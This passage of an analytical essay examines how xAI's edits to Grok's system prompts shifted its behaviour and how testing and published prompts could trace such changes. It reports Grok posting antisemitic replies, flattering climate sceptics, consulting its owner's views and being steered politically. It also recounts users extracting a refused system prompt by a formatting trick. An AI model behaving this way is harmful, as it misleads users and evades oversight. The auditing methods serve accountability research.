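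Campbell had already faced the opposite complaint, from laboratory scientists who found his methods too loose. He replied that "the mere possibility of some alternative explanation is not enough" to invalidate an experiment; the alternative must be plausible. He was also willing to use an imperfect comparison when nothing better was available. Van de Poel says that his list of conditions is not a checklist and that other moral reasons can override them. Neither requires a company to run anything as rigorous as a clinical trial before it edits a chatbot's instructions.

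The objection is also a problem for defenders who rely on Dewey. Van de Poel traces the idea of experiments in society partly to Dewey, citing *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). In that book, Dewey explains that thinking experimentally means treating policies as working hypotheses, with "constant and well-equipped observation" of their consequences and a readiness to revise them. It doesn't mainly mean running laboratory-style experiments. Dewey's standard already rules out waiting for complaints and then changing the text without a record.

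Dewey also thought that experts could not do this by themselves. "The man who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches", he writes, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to repair it. The proper job of experts is to discover facts and make them known, so that other people can use them to judge policies. For this to work, inquiry must be public and its results must reach the people affected.

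The blog Emptywheel explains that, for Dewey, the people most affected by an issue make up its "public". Grok's public would include the users who tag it, the readers of its posts and the people it describes. Few of them could edit a system prompt well, but they can say how an answer affected them. A company can ask them before changing the prompt, for instance by showing draft answers to people from groups that Grok has insulted.

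Dewey was writing about democratic government, while xAI and Google are private companies whose users can leave. This difference weakens the case for giving the public a vote on every instruction, but does little to weaken the case for publishing what a company expected and found, because people who leave X still can't stop Grok from posting about them.

### Software that improves in use

Programmers could also reply that all software improves through use, as users find faults in one version and the company fixes them in the next. If every fault in a map application made its release an unethical experiment, nobody could publish software. Chatbots are even harder to perfect before release because they accept any request a user can type.

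But software companies don't usually rely on complaints alone. They also review changes and release them in stages. Chatbot makers accept both practices, at least on paper. OpenAI has run small user trials, Anthropic has promised gradual releases, and xAI has a review process for prompts. Two of the critic's standards, review and limited exposure, are therefore already part of ordinary product work.

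The defenders' argument has some merit, because a company that follows good practice will still have failures. OpenAI's trial users didn't prevent the release of a sycophantic model in April 2025, and the reviews that Google reportedly held didn't prevent the pictures of medieval kings. But the critic can reasonably expect those failures to reach fewer people and the company to know more about their causes.

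### An owner's preferences

On both readings so far, xAI was trying to make Grok better and judged its edits by the results. A third reading is that xAI was applying its owner's preferences, and that the edits were neither trials nor errors. In Argyris's terms, Musk had set the thermostat, and xAI adjusted Grok's instructions until the answers matched his setting.

The best evidence comes from an analysis by The New York Times. According to The Decoder, the newspaper used xAI's interface for developers to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Reporters recreated older versions of the chatbot by supplying the system prompts xAI had used at different times. One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to decide "without neutral statistics". In June, Musk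 complained about the chatbot's answer on this subject. With the prompt of 6 July, Grok replied that data and analysis suggested the left "has been associated with more violent incidents".

By 11 July, xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those on government and the economy, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that one user posted an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and pointed to "needed reforms like Project 2025", a conservative plan for the American government. Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* adds that xAI's adjustments led Grok to present declining fertility as the greatest threat to civilisation, a concern Musk has often voiced.

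The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is the kind of comparison Campbell wanted, and it makes the system prompts a more likely cause of the tilt than the training. The reconstruction may differ from what users saw on X, since the reporters could supply only the prompts they knew about. The test also used only 41 questions, which is a small sample of political questions.

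Other findings suggest that Grok's political shift was not fully controlled. About a third of the answers moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports the newspaper's view that this may show how hard it is to steer a chatbot politically. Later changes moved Grok back toward neutrality, according to Digital Watch. An owner who only wanted Grok to repeat his opinions would be unlikely to choose these results, but one who tried to steer it and did so clumsily could have produced them.

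xAI rejects this reading. It describes Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" and committed to "political neutrality". A defender can also point to Babuschkin's denial in February, reported by Nolan, that Musk was involved, and to the July instruction against adopting Musk's opinions, which The Decoder quoted.

Argyris and Schön would call the promise of neutrality an "espoused theory", which is what people say when asked how they act. They contrast it with the "theory-in-use", which observers have to infer from behaviour. The instruction against adopting Musk's opinions is behaviour, and it counts in xAI's favour. But it applied to opinions the model looked up and didn't affect what xAI's staff wrote into the prompt. Babuschkin's denial covers only the February line, and nothing published contradicts it. xAI has offered no comparable denial for the 6 July line, which followed Musk's complaints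 in both timing and wording.

A commercial motive could explain some of the same evidence. The Decoder thinks xAI tailored the public version to a specific audience on X, and many users there shared Musk's view that Grok was too "woke". A company might serve that audience even if its owner had no strong opinions. For the 6 July edit, however, the best-supported explanation is that xAI wanted to steer Grok towards Musk's preferences. That explains the aim but not how xAI chose the wording, which may well have been by trial and error.

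## Could tests have caught the failures and found their causes?

xAI may have found the wording of its 6 July line by trial and error, but it could have tried the wording on test requests before trying it on the public. Whether such a test catches a failure depends on how often the failure occurs and which requests the testers choose.

### How many requests a test needs

Suppose a chatbot gives a bad answer to one in 1,000 requests on average, and its maker runs 200 test requests before releasing a change. The probability that all 200 answers are good is (1 − 1/1,000)^200, or about 82%, so the test has only an 18% chance of finding a bad one. For a 95% chance, the company needs n requests, where 0.999^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000.

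To have a 95% chance of seeing a rare failure at least once, testers need to send a number of requests roughly equal to three divided by the failure rate. That is 300 requests for a failure that occurs once in 100 replies and 30,000 for one that occurs once in 10,000. If 3,000 requests produce no bad answer, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, but a bot that writes a million replies a day could still produce up to 1,000 bad ones.

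Somebody also has to judge 3,000 answers, and researchers often use other language models for this. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 classify and score 22,500 answers to mostly political test questions. The two models agreed 93.9% of the time. A human coder checked a sample of 700 answers, and 78% of the coder's scores were within one point of the models' scores on a scale from 0 to 10.

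That is good enough for comparing averages, but rare failures are harder to find. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers, a run of 3,000 requests with three bad answers produces about 30 false alarms. Staff then have to read about 33 answers to find the three, which is still much less work than reading all 3,000.

### Failures that a short list would have found

Users got false pictures from Gemini with ordinary wording, so the failures weren't rare among historical requests. Nobody has published how often they occurred, but if half of all requests for medieval kings failed, five such requests would produce at least one bad picture 97% of the time.

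A much larger random test could do worse than the five requests. If 1% of users' picture requests are historical and half of those fail, one request in 200 fails overall, and 200 randomly chosen requests have only a 63% chance of including a failure. To write the five requests, though, someone has to think of testing medieval kings. A colleague who knew that Gemini was meant to vary ethnicity whenever the user hadn't named one could have asked which requests imply an ethnicity without naming it.

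Ordinary questions would also have exposed Grok's failure in May 2025, when it brought up South Africa in replies about baseball. Even if only 5% of replies did this, a test of 60 questions on other topics would have had about a 95% chance of catching it. But whoever edited the prompt bypassed xAI's review and would presumably have bypassed a voluntary test too. xAI could prevent this by making its servers reject any prompt that hasn't passed the tests.

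According to xAI, the July code update restored retired instructions. A different check could have caught this, using a program to compare the assembled prompt with the approved text while ignoring parts that the code fills in each time, such as the date. It would have found the extra instructions before the model produced any answers.

The February line is the hardest to catch by testing. A tester could have asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and received an answer that left out Musk, but the person who wrote the line wanted that answer. A test can't catch a failure if the people who judge the results count it as a success. Having a second person read the line would have been more useful than testing.

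### Failures that appear only in conversation

A test also has to resemble the way people use the chatbot. In a preregistered study, the political scientist Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, including Grok 4.3. In most of them, a scripted user revealed a view on a topic over seven messages, asked a question about it and then pressed twice for a direct answer. He ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and user identity.

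When users revealed nothing about their views, Grok 4.3's answers on climate change averaged 9.64 on a scale where 10 represents the scientific consensus. The average fell to 6.78 with strongly sceptical users. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics agreed with them outright, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Grok would have passed a regression test on climate change made up of single questions.

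The @grok bot's failure in July 2025 was probably also of this kind, because xAI blamed instructions to match the tone of a thread. Ten threads full of jeering users might have produced several bad answers even if a list of neutral questions produced none. xAI says it simulated such threads after the failure.

In Timoneda's audit, Grok 4.3 condemned Nazism in every response, even when the user had expressed sympathy for the Nazi period. This suggests that such failures aren't common, but with only 50 conversations with sympathetic users, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. The result also may not apply to the bot on X, which may run on different instructions, because Timoneda tested Grok through xAI's interface for developers.

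Releasing a change to a small share of users partly solves this problem, because real users supply the requests, threads and provocations. If a bot writes a million replies a day and 1% of them use the new instructions, the company gets 10,000 trials a day. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies will then appear about ten times on the first day, with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of not appearing at all.

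Those ten replies still reach people, and on X anyone can read them. The company also has to find them among 10,000 before a user does, so a small release works only with good monitoring. A small release is best used after a test, to catch failures nobody thought to look for.

### Why a fault can stop when a line goes

On 8 July 2025, xAI removed its line on "politically incorrect" claims from Grok's published prompt, and the antisemitic posts stopped. This doesn't show that the line caused them, because any of several other changes could have stopped them even if the line had no effect. xAI had also switched the bot off and, by its own account, deleted the revived instructions. The next day, according to PolitiFact, it replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4. The surrounding posts had changed too, because xAI was deleting Grok's worst replies and the users who had goaded the bot got no more answers.

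Comparing one answer from before a change with one from after it has the same weakness. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* cites an earlier answer, found by NBC News, in which Grok criticised "antisemitic myths" about Jewish control of Hollywood. After the update, Grok said that Jewish executives dominated the big studios and that critics linked this to progressive themes in films. MS NOW acknowledges that Grok's replies to the same prompt vary, which makes it hard to tie any one reply to a specific cue, and that xAI may have made other changes privately. It still concludes that the recent edits were apparently the cause, which was reasonable to suspect at the time but not established.

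According to WBUR (2025), Grok first named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok then named low fertility instead. Musk's promise and the direction of the change make it very likely that xAI intervened, but we can't tell from the two answers whether it changed one line of the prompt, several lines or something outside the prompt.

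Two causes can also combine. The following invented numbers of bad replies per 10,000 show how this could have happened in July.

| | Without the 6 July line | With the 6 July line |
|---|---|---|
| Without the revived instructions | 2 | 8 |
| With the revived instructions | 10 | 60 |

With both texts in place, a tester sees 60 bad replies. Removing the revived instructions cuts that to 8, and removing the 6 July line instead cuts it to 10. A tester who tries only one of these removals will blame whichever text they removed. That text does have a real effect, but most of the harm comes from the two texts together.

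xAI's ablation tests may have this limitation. They singled out three passages among the revived instructions, but xAI didn't say whether the 6 July line was in the prompt during the tests. The results therefore don't clear the line, and Willison's guess that it was at the root of the problem could be partly right even if xAI's explanation is true.

### What a one-line comparison requires

A company can test what a line does by running the same model on the same requests with two prompts that differ only in that line. For a bot on X, the company has to save the thread above each request and any search results in advance, so that the model gets the same material with both prompts. It repeats each request many times, because two answers may differ by chance. Whoever grades the answers shouldn't know which prompt produced them.

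A useful third version of the prompt replaces the suspect line with a harmless one of similar length. Almost any edit changes a model's answers a little, so comparing the prompt with and without the line can't show whether the line's meaning mattered. For the July failure, xAI would have needed to test all four combinations in the table.

When failures are rare, a test needs many runs to show whether a line in the instructions makes them more common. Suppose a line raises the rate of bad answers from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000. With 1,000 runs of each version, the company can expect one bad answer without the line and three with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 10,000 runs each, it can expect 10 and 30. If the line had no effect, there would be about a 1 in 900 chance that at least 30 of 40 bad answers came from the version with it.

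A company can generate 20,000 short answers with less trouble than a week of bad publicity would cause, and it needs fewer if it chooses requests that often provoke the failure. When Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's prompt in this way in April 2026, it found that a word limit was causing harm that weeks of earlier testing had missed.

### Detecting a changed prompt from outside

Outsiders can rarely choose which prompt a public chatbot runs on, but they can ask it the same questions every week. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) tested whether this is enough to detect a change to the prompt. They adapted a method that Levin and colleagues had devised to check whether a service uses a copied prompt.

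The method starts with two batches of answers to the same open-ended questions, with several answers to each question in each batch. A program turns every answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers average the lists in each batch, which gives μ₁ and μ₂, and compute their cosine similarity:

s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (‖μ₁‖ ‖μ₂‖)

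The similarity s is 1 if the two averages point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows. Because answers vary even when nothing has changed, s is almost never exactly 1. To test whether it is unusually low, the researchers pool the two batches of answers to each question, split them at random into two new batches and compute s again, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a similarity at least as low as the real one. If it is below 0.05, the method reports a change.

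To try this on a real prompt, Kröger and Barkett wrote a variant of xAI's published Grok 4 prompt that was biased towards a conservative Christian worldview. They used GPT-4o to generate questions meant to bring out political, social and religious attitudes without asking for opinions directly. The method flagged all 37 comparisons in which the two batches came from different prompts, and none of the 13 in which both came from the original. With short invented prompts for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, it was right in 95% to 100% of cases. Some of those prompts made the model believe in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention this.

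Only the prompt differed between the batches, which is the main condition for a one-line comparison, so the researchers can say that their edit caused the shift. The 37 successes all involve that edit, so they show that the method detects it reliably but don't establish whether it would detect a subtler one. Kröger and Barkett would have liked to use a biased prompt from public use, such as Grok's in May, but xAI never published the text.

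The method is very sensitive but reveals little about what changed. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a prompt could set it off. An outside observer can't use it to determine whether the answers have become better or worse, or whether the company changed the prompt, retrained the model or gave it different search results. An observer who used it once a day with a threshold of 0.05 should expect about 18 false alarms a year. It would be most useful for deciding when to look more closely.

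### Grok's answers under successive prompts

The New York Times analysis that found Grok had shifted to the right by 11 July 2025 compared prompts that xAI had used with the public. That makes it more relevant to the July failure than a test of invented prompts. Reporters asked the 41 questions repeatedly and collected thousands of answers, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025). If they used the same model throughout, as the method implies, the differences between versions come from the prompts.

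The overall count is weaker evidence than it looks. If "more than half" of 41 questions means 21 and "about a third" means 14, then 21 of the 35 answers that moved went to the right. If a coin toss had decided each direction, at least 21 would have gone to the right about 16% of the time.

The pattern over time is more convincing. heise online reports that answers had moved steadily to the right since May, but shifted sharply to the left with the first update after the antisemitic posts. That shift lasted only days, and The Decoder reports that on 15 July xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed "politically incorrect" answers. One shift after one edit could be a coincidence, but it is much harder to find another explanation when answers move both left and right as the prompt changes.

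Still, the test can't show which line caused the change. The prompt of 6 July differed from the May version in several lines, including one on political incorrectness and one on biased media. The Decoder also reports that Grok said on 8 July that there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July called this idea "subjective fluff" and said there were only two. One of the new instructions of 11 July was not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". That line doesn't mention gender, so it may have changed the answer indirectly, or another edit may have changed it. Reporters could find out by adding the new lines one at a time.

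The Decoder writes that Grok "still leaned left" on social issues such as abortion, while the Times, in a passage quoted by FlowingData, says these answers had moved to the left. The Times's own wording is the better source, and the difference matters because an unchanged lean could come from training that the prompts failed to override.

### When the model changes too

Timoneda's audit compares two versions of Grok. He put the abortion conversations to Grok 3 in early February 2026 and repeated them with Grok 4.3 in July. Scores run from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases) and, unless otherwise marked in the table, cover only answers that took a position.

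| | Grok 3, February 2026 | Grok 4.3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal users | 9.2 (strongly liberal) | 4.7, 4.6 and 3.9 in the three successive answers |
| Moderately conservative users | 1.9 | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative users | 0 (two answers only) | 0.83 |
| All answers, with refusals counted as 5 | 5.10 | 4.72 |

Grok 3 told both liberal and conservative users roughly what they wanted to hear. Grok 4.3 still did this for conservatives but not for liberals. Timoneda concludes that the newer version leans significantly more conservative, but nearly all of the shift comes from its answers to liberal users, since moderate conservatives got somewhat milder answers than before.

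A simpler test would have missed the change. The overall average, with refusals counted as neutral, moved by less than half a point. Grok 3 also took a position in at most 8% of its answers until the user pressed a second time, so a test that asked one question per conversation would have recorded almost only refusals.

Timoneda acknowledges that his design can't show why the answers changed, and that he can't tell whether xAI intended the change or whether it was a side effect of other training decisions. By the beginning of March 2026, about a month after his first round, xAI had begun to release a test version of Grok 4.20, which Musk and X promoted as the least "politically correct" chatbot, according to Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. That promotion makes an intended change more plausible, but it doesn't show what produced the answers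 in July.

The registered design also didn't include the February conversations, and only GPT-5.5 scored the comparison. Other researchers can't settle these doubts by repeating the work, because Grok 3 can no longer be queried. Nobody outside xAI can run the old model with the new prompt, or with no prompt, to separate the prompt's effect from that of the training. Timoneda could make the comparison only because he had saved his February transcripts.

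### A search that no line requested

Even a complete set of old prompts would explain only part of what Grok did. No published line told Grok 4 to look up Musk's opinions, and Ars Technica's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk’s views* reports that the prompt encouraged the model to use diverse sources on controversial subjects. When Willison asked about Israel and the Palestinians, Grok instead searched X for Musk's posts containing words such as "Gaza" and "Hamas", and answered "Israel". Its displayed reasoning included the sentence "Elon Musk's stance could provide context, given his influence".

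A tester who recorded only Grok's answer would have had no reason to suspect its source. The fault was visible in the search log, so a useful test of a chatbot that can search has to record its searches too. It also has to repeat the question, because the searches can vary. Two other people saw Grok search for Musk's views, but another user reported that it searched for its own earlier positions and chose "Palestine".

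Willison's discovery, which Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) called a "smoking gun", shows that Musk's opinions could influence the answers, but it is weak evidence that somebody had ordered this. An explicit order to follow Musk should have produced more consistent behaviour, though four users' reports are too few to measure how often the search occurred. Willison's explanation, that the model inferred the relevance of Musk's views from his ownership of xAI, fits the variation better. It also fits xAI's statement that it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

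xAI then dealt with the searches by adding lines to the prompt. A new line can therefore stop behaviour that no earlier line had caused, just as earplugs can stop a hotel guest from hearing traffic without having anything to do with the cars. To find out whether the prompt had contributed at all, xAI could have asked the question many times with an empty system prompt. If Grok still searched for Musk's posts, the training alone would be enough to explain it.

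The same check gives a different result for Grok's political tilt, which was much weaker in the business version without the public instructions. Timoneda also found that, of the six systems he tested, only Grok adjusted its answers on gun control to the views on abortion that a user had expressed earlier in the conversation. Prompts are a less likely explanation for this, because it is hard to imagine anyone writing an instruction to do it.

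A chatbot's behaviour depends on both its training and its prompt, so the same prompt can have different effects in different models. A company that replaces the model has to rerun its regression tests, even if nobody has edited the prompt.

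## Can outsiders check what was changed?

The New York Times could explain more about Grok's answers than Timoneda because it had the old prompts, which xAI had begun publishing in May 2025. How much outsiders can learn from these files depends on whether xAI keeps them complete and up to date and uses the same text on its servers.

### What xAI publishes

xAI keeps the prompts on GitHub in a repository called grok-prompts, which is a folder of files with a record of changes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that reviews AI companies' safety practices, listed its contents in late 2025. There were prompts for Grok 3, for Grok 4 on grok.com and X, for the @grok bot and for a feature on X called Grok Explain. xAI had also included text that it puts in front of requests from developers who build on Grok. The licence allows anyone to copy and reuse the files, but SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*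 points out that people who build on them have to share their own versions on the same terms.

When xAI uploads a change, GitHub shows the deleted and added lines with a date and an identifier such as c5de4a1. Each identifier is calculated from the files and the previous change's identifier, so if xAI rewrote an old entry, all the later identifiers would change, and anyone who had kept a copy could notice. By September 2026, other users had made 500 copies, according to SpaceXAI's GitHub page. xAI would therefore find it hard to falsify the published history unnoticed, but it still decides what to upload and when.

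xAI had also invited the public to comment on every change. Its repository had 46 open issues (comments and complaints that nobody has closed) in autumn 2025, when SpaceXAI's page last listed an update on 2 September, and 66 a year later. People were evidently still writing to xAI, though an issue can stay open after somebody has answered it.

### Four edits from July 2025

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces four edits to the prompt for xAI's "Ask Grok" function. It dates the deletion of the line on "politically incorrect" claims to 9 July 2025, but Peters noticed on the evening of 8 July that the line was gone. Both dates are probably right, because the researchers work in Germany, where it was already 3:50 a.m. on 9 July.

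On 12 July, within a day of its apology, xAI gave the same function permission to be "politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated". The apology didn't mention the old permission or a new one, but readers could find the change on GitHub.

On 15 July, xAI deleted a passage that allowed vulgarity, encouraged dry humour and told Grok to "never parrot the crap from context". The last instruction looks like an attempt to stop Grok from echoing hateful threads, which xAI had named as a cause of the July posts. Outsiders can see that xAI deleted this instruction, but not whether it did so because the instruction had failed or only because it wanted to remove the vulgarity.

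Publishing the instructions doesn't prevent mistakes about what caused a failure. Neumann and her co-authors write that xAI blamed the July posts on "unauthorized changes", but xAI gave that explanation for the May episode. Outsiders can't use the repository to settle what happened in February or May, because xAI started it after both episodes.

### Instructions that GitHub didn't show

On 8 July 2025, the repository didn't contain all the text that xAI later blamed. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, gives the example of the line that told Grok "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", which isn't in the published history.

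This doesn't refute xAI's explanation, because the company may have retired these instructions before it began publishing its prompts in May. But if the explanation is correct, the bot ran on the old instructions for 16 hours while GitHub showed a prompt without them. The repository contains templates, which don't show what other code adds before the text reaches the model.

Willison called xAI's practice of updating the repository by hand "clearly not adequate for the job". He wanted the files to update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. That would prevent delays and forgotten uploads, but the revived instructions probably still wouldn't have appeared in the repository unless xAI had published the assembled text instead of the template.

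When a company doesn't publish its prompts, outsiders have to get the text from the chatbot, which is less reliable. A subscriber reported that Grok 4 Heavy had refused to show its system prompt and, when asked, had confirmed that it had instructions not to. Another user got it to print what looked like the prompt by asking it to replace the formatting tags, which suggested that the website had failed to display the tags. But Willison said Grok 4 Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt in a web search, so he couldn't tell which explanation was right.

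### Does the published text match what runs?

Even a complete repository would leave this question open. Researchers have met the same problem with the code that chooses posts for X's "For You" feed, much of which X has published. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code to see where the trail ended. They sorted the parts into four classes:

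- **Class I:** The logic and its settings are both public.
- **Class II:** The logic is public, but the company sets the values elsewhere.
- **Class III:** Outsiders can see that the code calls a service, but not how the service works.
- **Class IV:** Only the name of the part is public.

They found 13 places where code in active use depended on something X had not released. The parts that decide which posts to filter out and how to rank the rest were mostly in the last two classes. X now uses Grok to label, moderate and help rank posts, but the release doesn't include the prompts for this work.

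Grok's published chat prompts would mostly belong in Class II, because a program fills in their placeholders and sets their switches in each conversation. Bekavac and Mayer also cite earlier work on a more basic limit, that outsiders can't confirm that the code a company discloses is the code it runs.

Outsiders can indirectly test whether a published prompt is the one in use by giving it to the same model through xAI's developer interface and comparing the answers with the public chatbot's. Kröger and Barkett's statistical method would suit this comparison. A clear difference would suggest that something besides the published text affected the chatbot's answers, but that could be search results or the surrounding thread rather than a hidden instruction.

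An auditor with access to the servers could determine what was changed. According to RSE Magazine's *Grok Build*, Musk promised such an audit for X in July 2026, after users found that xAI's coding assistant had uploaded their files to the company's servers. He said X would publish all of its source code and invite outside auditors to confirm that the code matched the running system. The magazine was sceptical because Musk had promised in January to update X's published code monthly, and no updates had appeared in the following six months.

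xAI did publish the assistant's source code, about 844,530 lines of it, as The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach* reports. As with Grok's prompts, it did so after a scandal. Users could see that remnants of the upload function were still in the code, although xAI had disabled it.

Public records of changes can also become unreliable. Each article on Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, has a log of the edits readers suggested and whether the system accepted them. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined 34,519 pages and found no decisions from the previous three months. The status of many older edits had also changed from "accepted" to "rejected".

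An archived log listed ten early edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales as approved. The live site listed nine of them as rejected, although the article appeared to include their contents. A mass rewrite in March probably caused the discrepancy by breaking the links between suggestions and the passages they referred to. The researchers could detect it only because the Tow Center for Digital Journalism had saved the earlier log. A similar change to the record of Grok's prompts would be easier to detect, because many people have copies of the repository.

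### The updates stopped in November 2025

In May 2026, SourcePulse, a site that tracks software projects, reported that the grok-prompts repository had last changed six months earlier, but the same page still described it as "actively updated". SpaceXAI's own GitHub page shows that xAI last updated grok-prompts on 18 November 2025, but was still updating other repositories on 10 September 2026, almost ten months later.

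The last update came a day after the date on xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, so it was probably connected with that release. According to the card, xAI tested Grok 4.1 with its "production system prompt". The scores therefore depend on both the model and the prompt, and anyone who wants to repeat the tests needs both.

xAI might have had nothing to publish because its prompts hadn't changed, but this is unlikely. It has since released Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, and its Grok 3 prompt began by telling the model which version it was. If xAI kept that practice, it had to change at least one line for each new version. The available evidence therefore suggests that xAI kept its promise for about six months and then stopped without publicly explaining why.

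Willison (2026) wrote in April, in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to publish the prompts of its chat products. He didn't mention xAI's repository, where old files are still online, but he is right about current prompts.

### Anthropic started earlier but leaves parts out

xAI wasn't the first company to publish its chatbot's prompts. According to the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 review, Anthropic released the full prompt for Claude 3 in March 2024 and has published its chat prompts regularly since August of that year. This was nine months before xAI began, and no public scandal about Claude's instructions seems to have forced it.

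Anthropic posts dated versions of each model's instructions, and Willison has turned them into a history that readers can compare line by line. A program checks for changes once a day, and an OpenAI model summarises them because Willison doesn't trust Claude to summarise text that may also be part of its own instructions (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*).

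This lets outsiders follow a single instruction over time. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 told the model to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic removed the line for Opus 4.7, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer needed it. In September 2026, Anthropic added the same rule to the prompt for another model, Claude Fable 5.1.

Readers can also compare the dates of edits with outside events. Anthropic added a long section against reproducing song lyrics within days of news that two music publishers were suing it over training on lyrics. Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. The timing makes a connection plausible, but Anthropic's prompt doesn't include a reason for the change, and neither do xAI's edits of July 2025.

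Anthropic's archive is incomplete too. Willison reported in April 2026 that it left out the text describing what tools such as web search do and how the model should use them. He asked Claude for the descriptions and got a list of 23 tools. In September, he found that the published prompt no longer included the rules for ending an abusive conversation, yet Claude could describe such rules in detail. Claude said the rules came from a separate block of text, and Anthropic has since confirmed that some of its instructions are missing from the archive.

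In October 2026, Anthropic's *System prompts* page suggested that one published prompt applied to every conversation in its apps. By late November, Anthropic had added that it published only one version, for "some chats with web search turned off". Other chats use versions that it doesn't publish. Someone who compares Claude's answers with the published prompt may be using the wrong text without knowing it.

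The archive also excludes Claude Code, so users of that product couldn't have found the April 2026 word limit there. For its chat products, Anthropic still gives outsiders more material to check than xAI does, because it has kept adding to its archive.

### Google and OpenAI

In both of its 2025 reviews, the Future of Life Institute assessed Google and OpenAI as having "no transparency" on system prompts for their most advanced models. Willison's April 2026 statement implies that Google had not begun publishing Gemini's chat prompts by then.

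| Company | Published chat prompts | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dated versions since August 2024 | Tool descriptions, other versions of the prompt, Claude Code |
| xAI | Files on GitHub from May to November 2025 | Text added by other code, all later changes |
| OpenAI | None, according to the 2025 reviews | The whole chat prompt |
| Google | None, according to the 2025 reviews | The whole chat prompt |

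Outsiders can sometimes show that hidden instructions exist without trusting the chatbot's description of them. In August 2025, Willison sent GPT-5 only the words "current date" through OpenAI's developer interface. The model replied with the correct date, which it couldn't have learned in training, so some hidden text must have supplied it. He then added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, and it gave the date in French, so the hidden text was still there. The test works for a fact like the date, but it wouldn't reveal an instruction to treat the media as biased.

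Publishing Gemini's system prompt might not explain an inaccurate image, because separate instructions can control how requests are rewritten. Showing users the rewritten request, as OpenAI already does for developers, would be more useful. Anyone who saw "South Asian" added to a request for a medieval British king would have known what had gone wrong.

### Grok's instructions in court

Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, sued xAI in the High Court in June 2026 over sexualised images of her that users had made with Grok that January. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images*, she accuses the company of misusing private information and breaching data protection law. She seeks damages and a court order requiring xAI to delete the images and stop Grok from producing new ones.

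Grok's system prompt is central to her case. Her lawyers allege that it contained an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". They argue that Grok therefore carried out requests that other chatbots would have refused. xAI had not filed a defence when JURIST reported the allegations.

The other lines her lawyers cite could help either side. GDN Online reports that one line barred Grok from helping users who were "clearly trying to engage in criminal activity", and another permitted dark or violent sexual content if it was fictional. xAI could argue that these lines excluded abusive images of a real person. Asato's lawyers could reply that a model instructed to assume good intent would rarely treat a user as clearly trying to commit a crime.

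The wording alone doesn't prove that the prompt caused the images, and a separate image model may have had its own instructions. But Asato's claim rests partly on xAI's responsibility for how it "designed, trained and instructed" Grok, and a prompt is direct evidence of what the company chose to tell its model.

Neither JURIST nor GDN Online reports where the lawyers found the wording. If they took it from GitHub, the dates would matter, because xAI's last published version before the January images was from 18 November 2025. That version would show what xAI had told the public, but the court might need xAI's internal records to establish what its servers were using.

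A company could conclude from this case that publishing prompts gives evidence to people who sue it. The lawsuit can't be why xAI published no prompts for Grok 4.20, since xAI began releasing that version months before Asato sued.

### Reasons for secrecy and what users want

Companies also have more respectable reasons for keeping prompts secret. Neumann and colleagues mention protecting commercial methods and the risk that users who can read safety rules will find ways around them. The second reason is strong for a list of forbidden chemicals or the exact terms that trigger a filter. It is much weaker for an instruction about which sources Grok may use, because readers need to know about such a restriction to judge Grok's answers.

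Prompts are also hard to keep secret. Users extracted Grok's February instruction within a week of Grok 3's release. In 2025, Willison asked ChatGPT for its study mode instructions in several ways and got the same text each time. Hiding a prompt may therefore keep it from most ordinary users but not from those most determined to get around it.

Neumann and colleagues examined which subjects official and leaked prompts cover, then surveyed 109 users about them. The participants overwhelmingly wanted to know what the prompts contained. They cared particularly about privacy and freedom from bias, and they wanted different amounts of control over different parts of the chatbot's behaviour.

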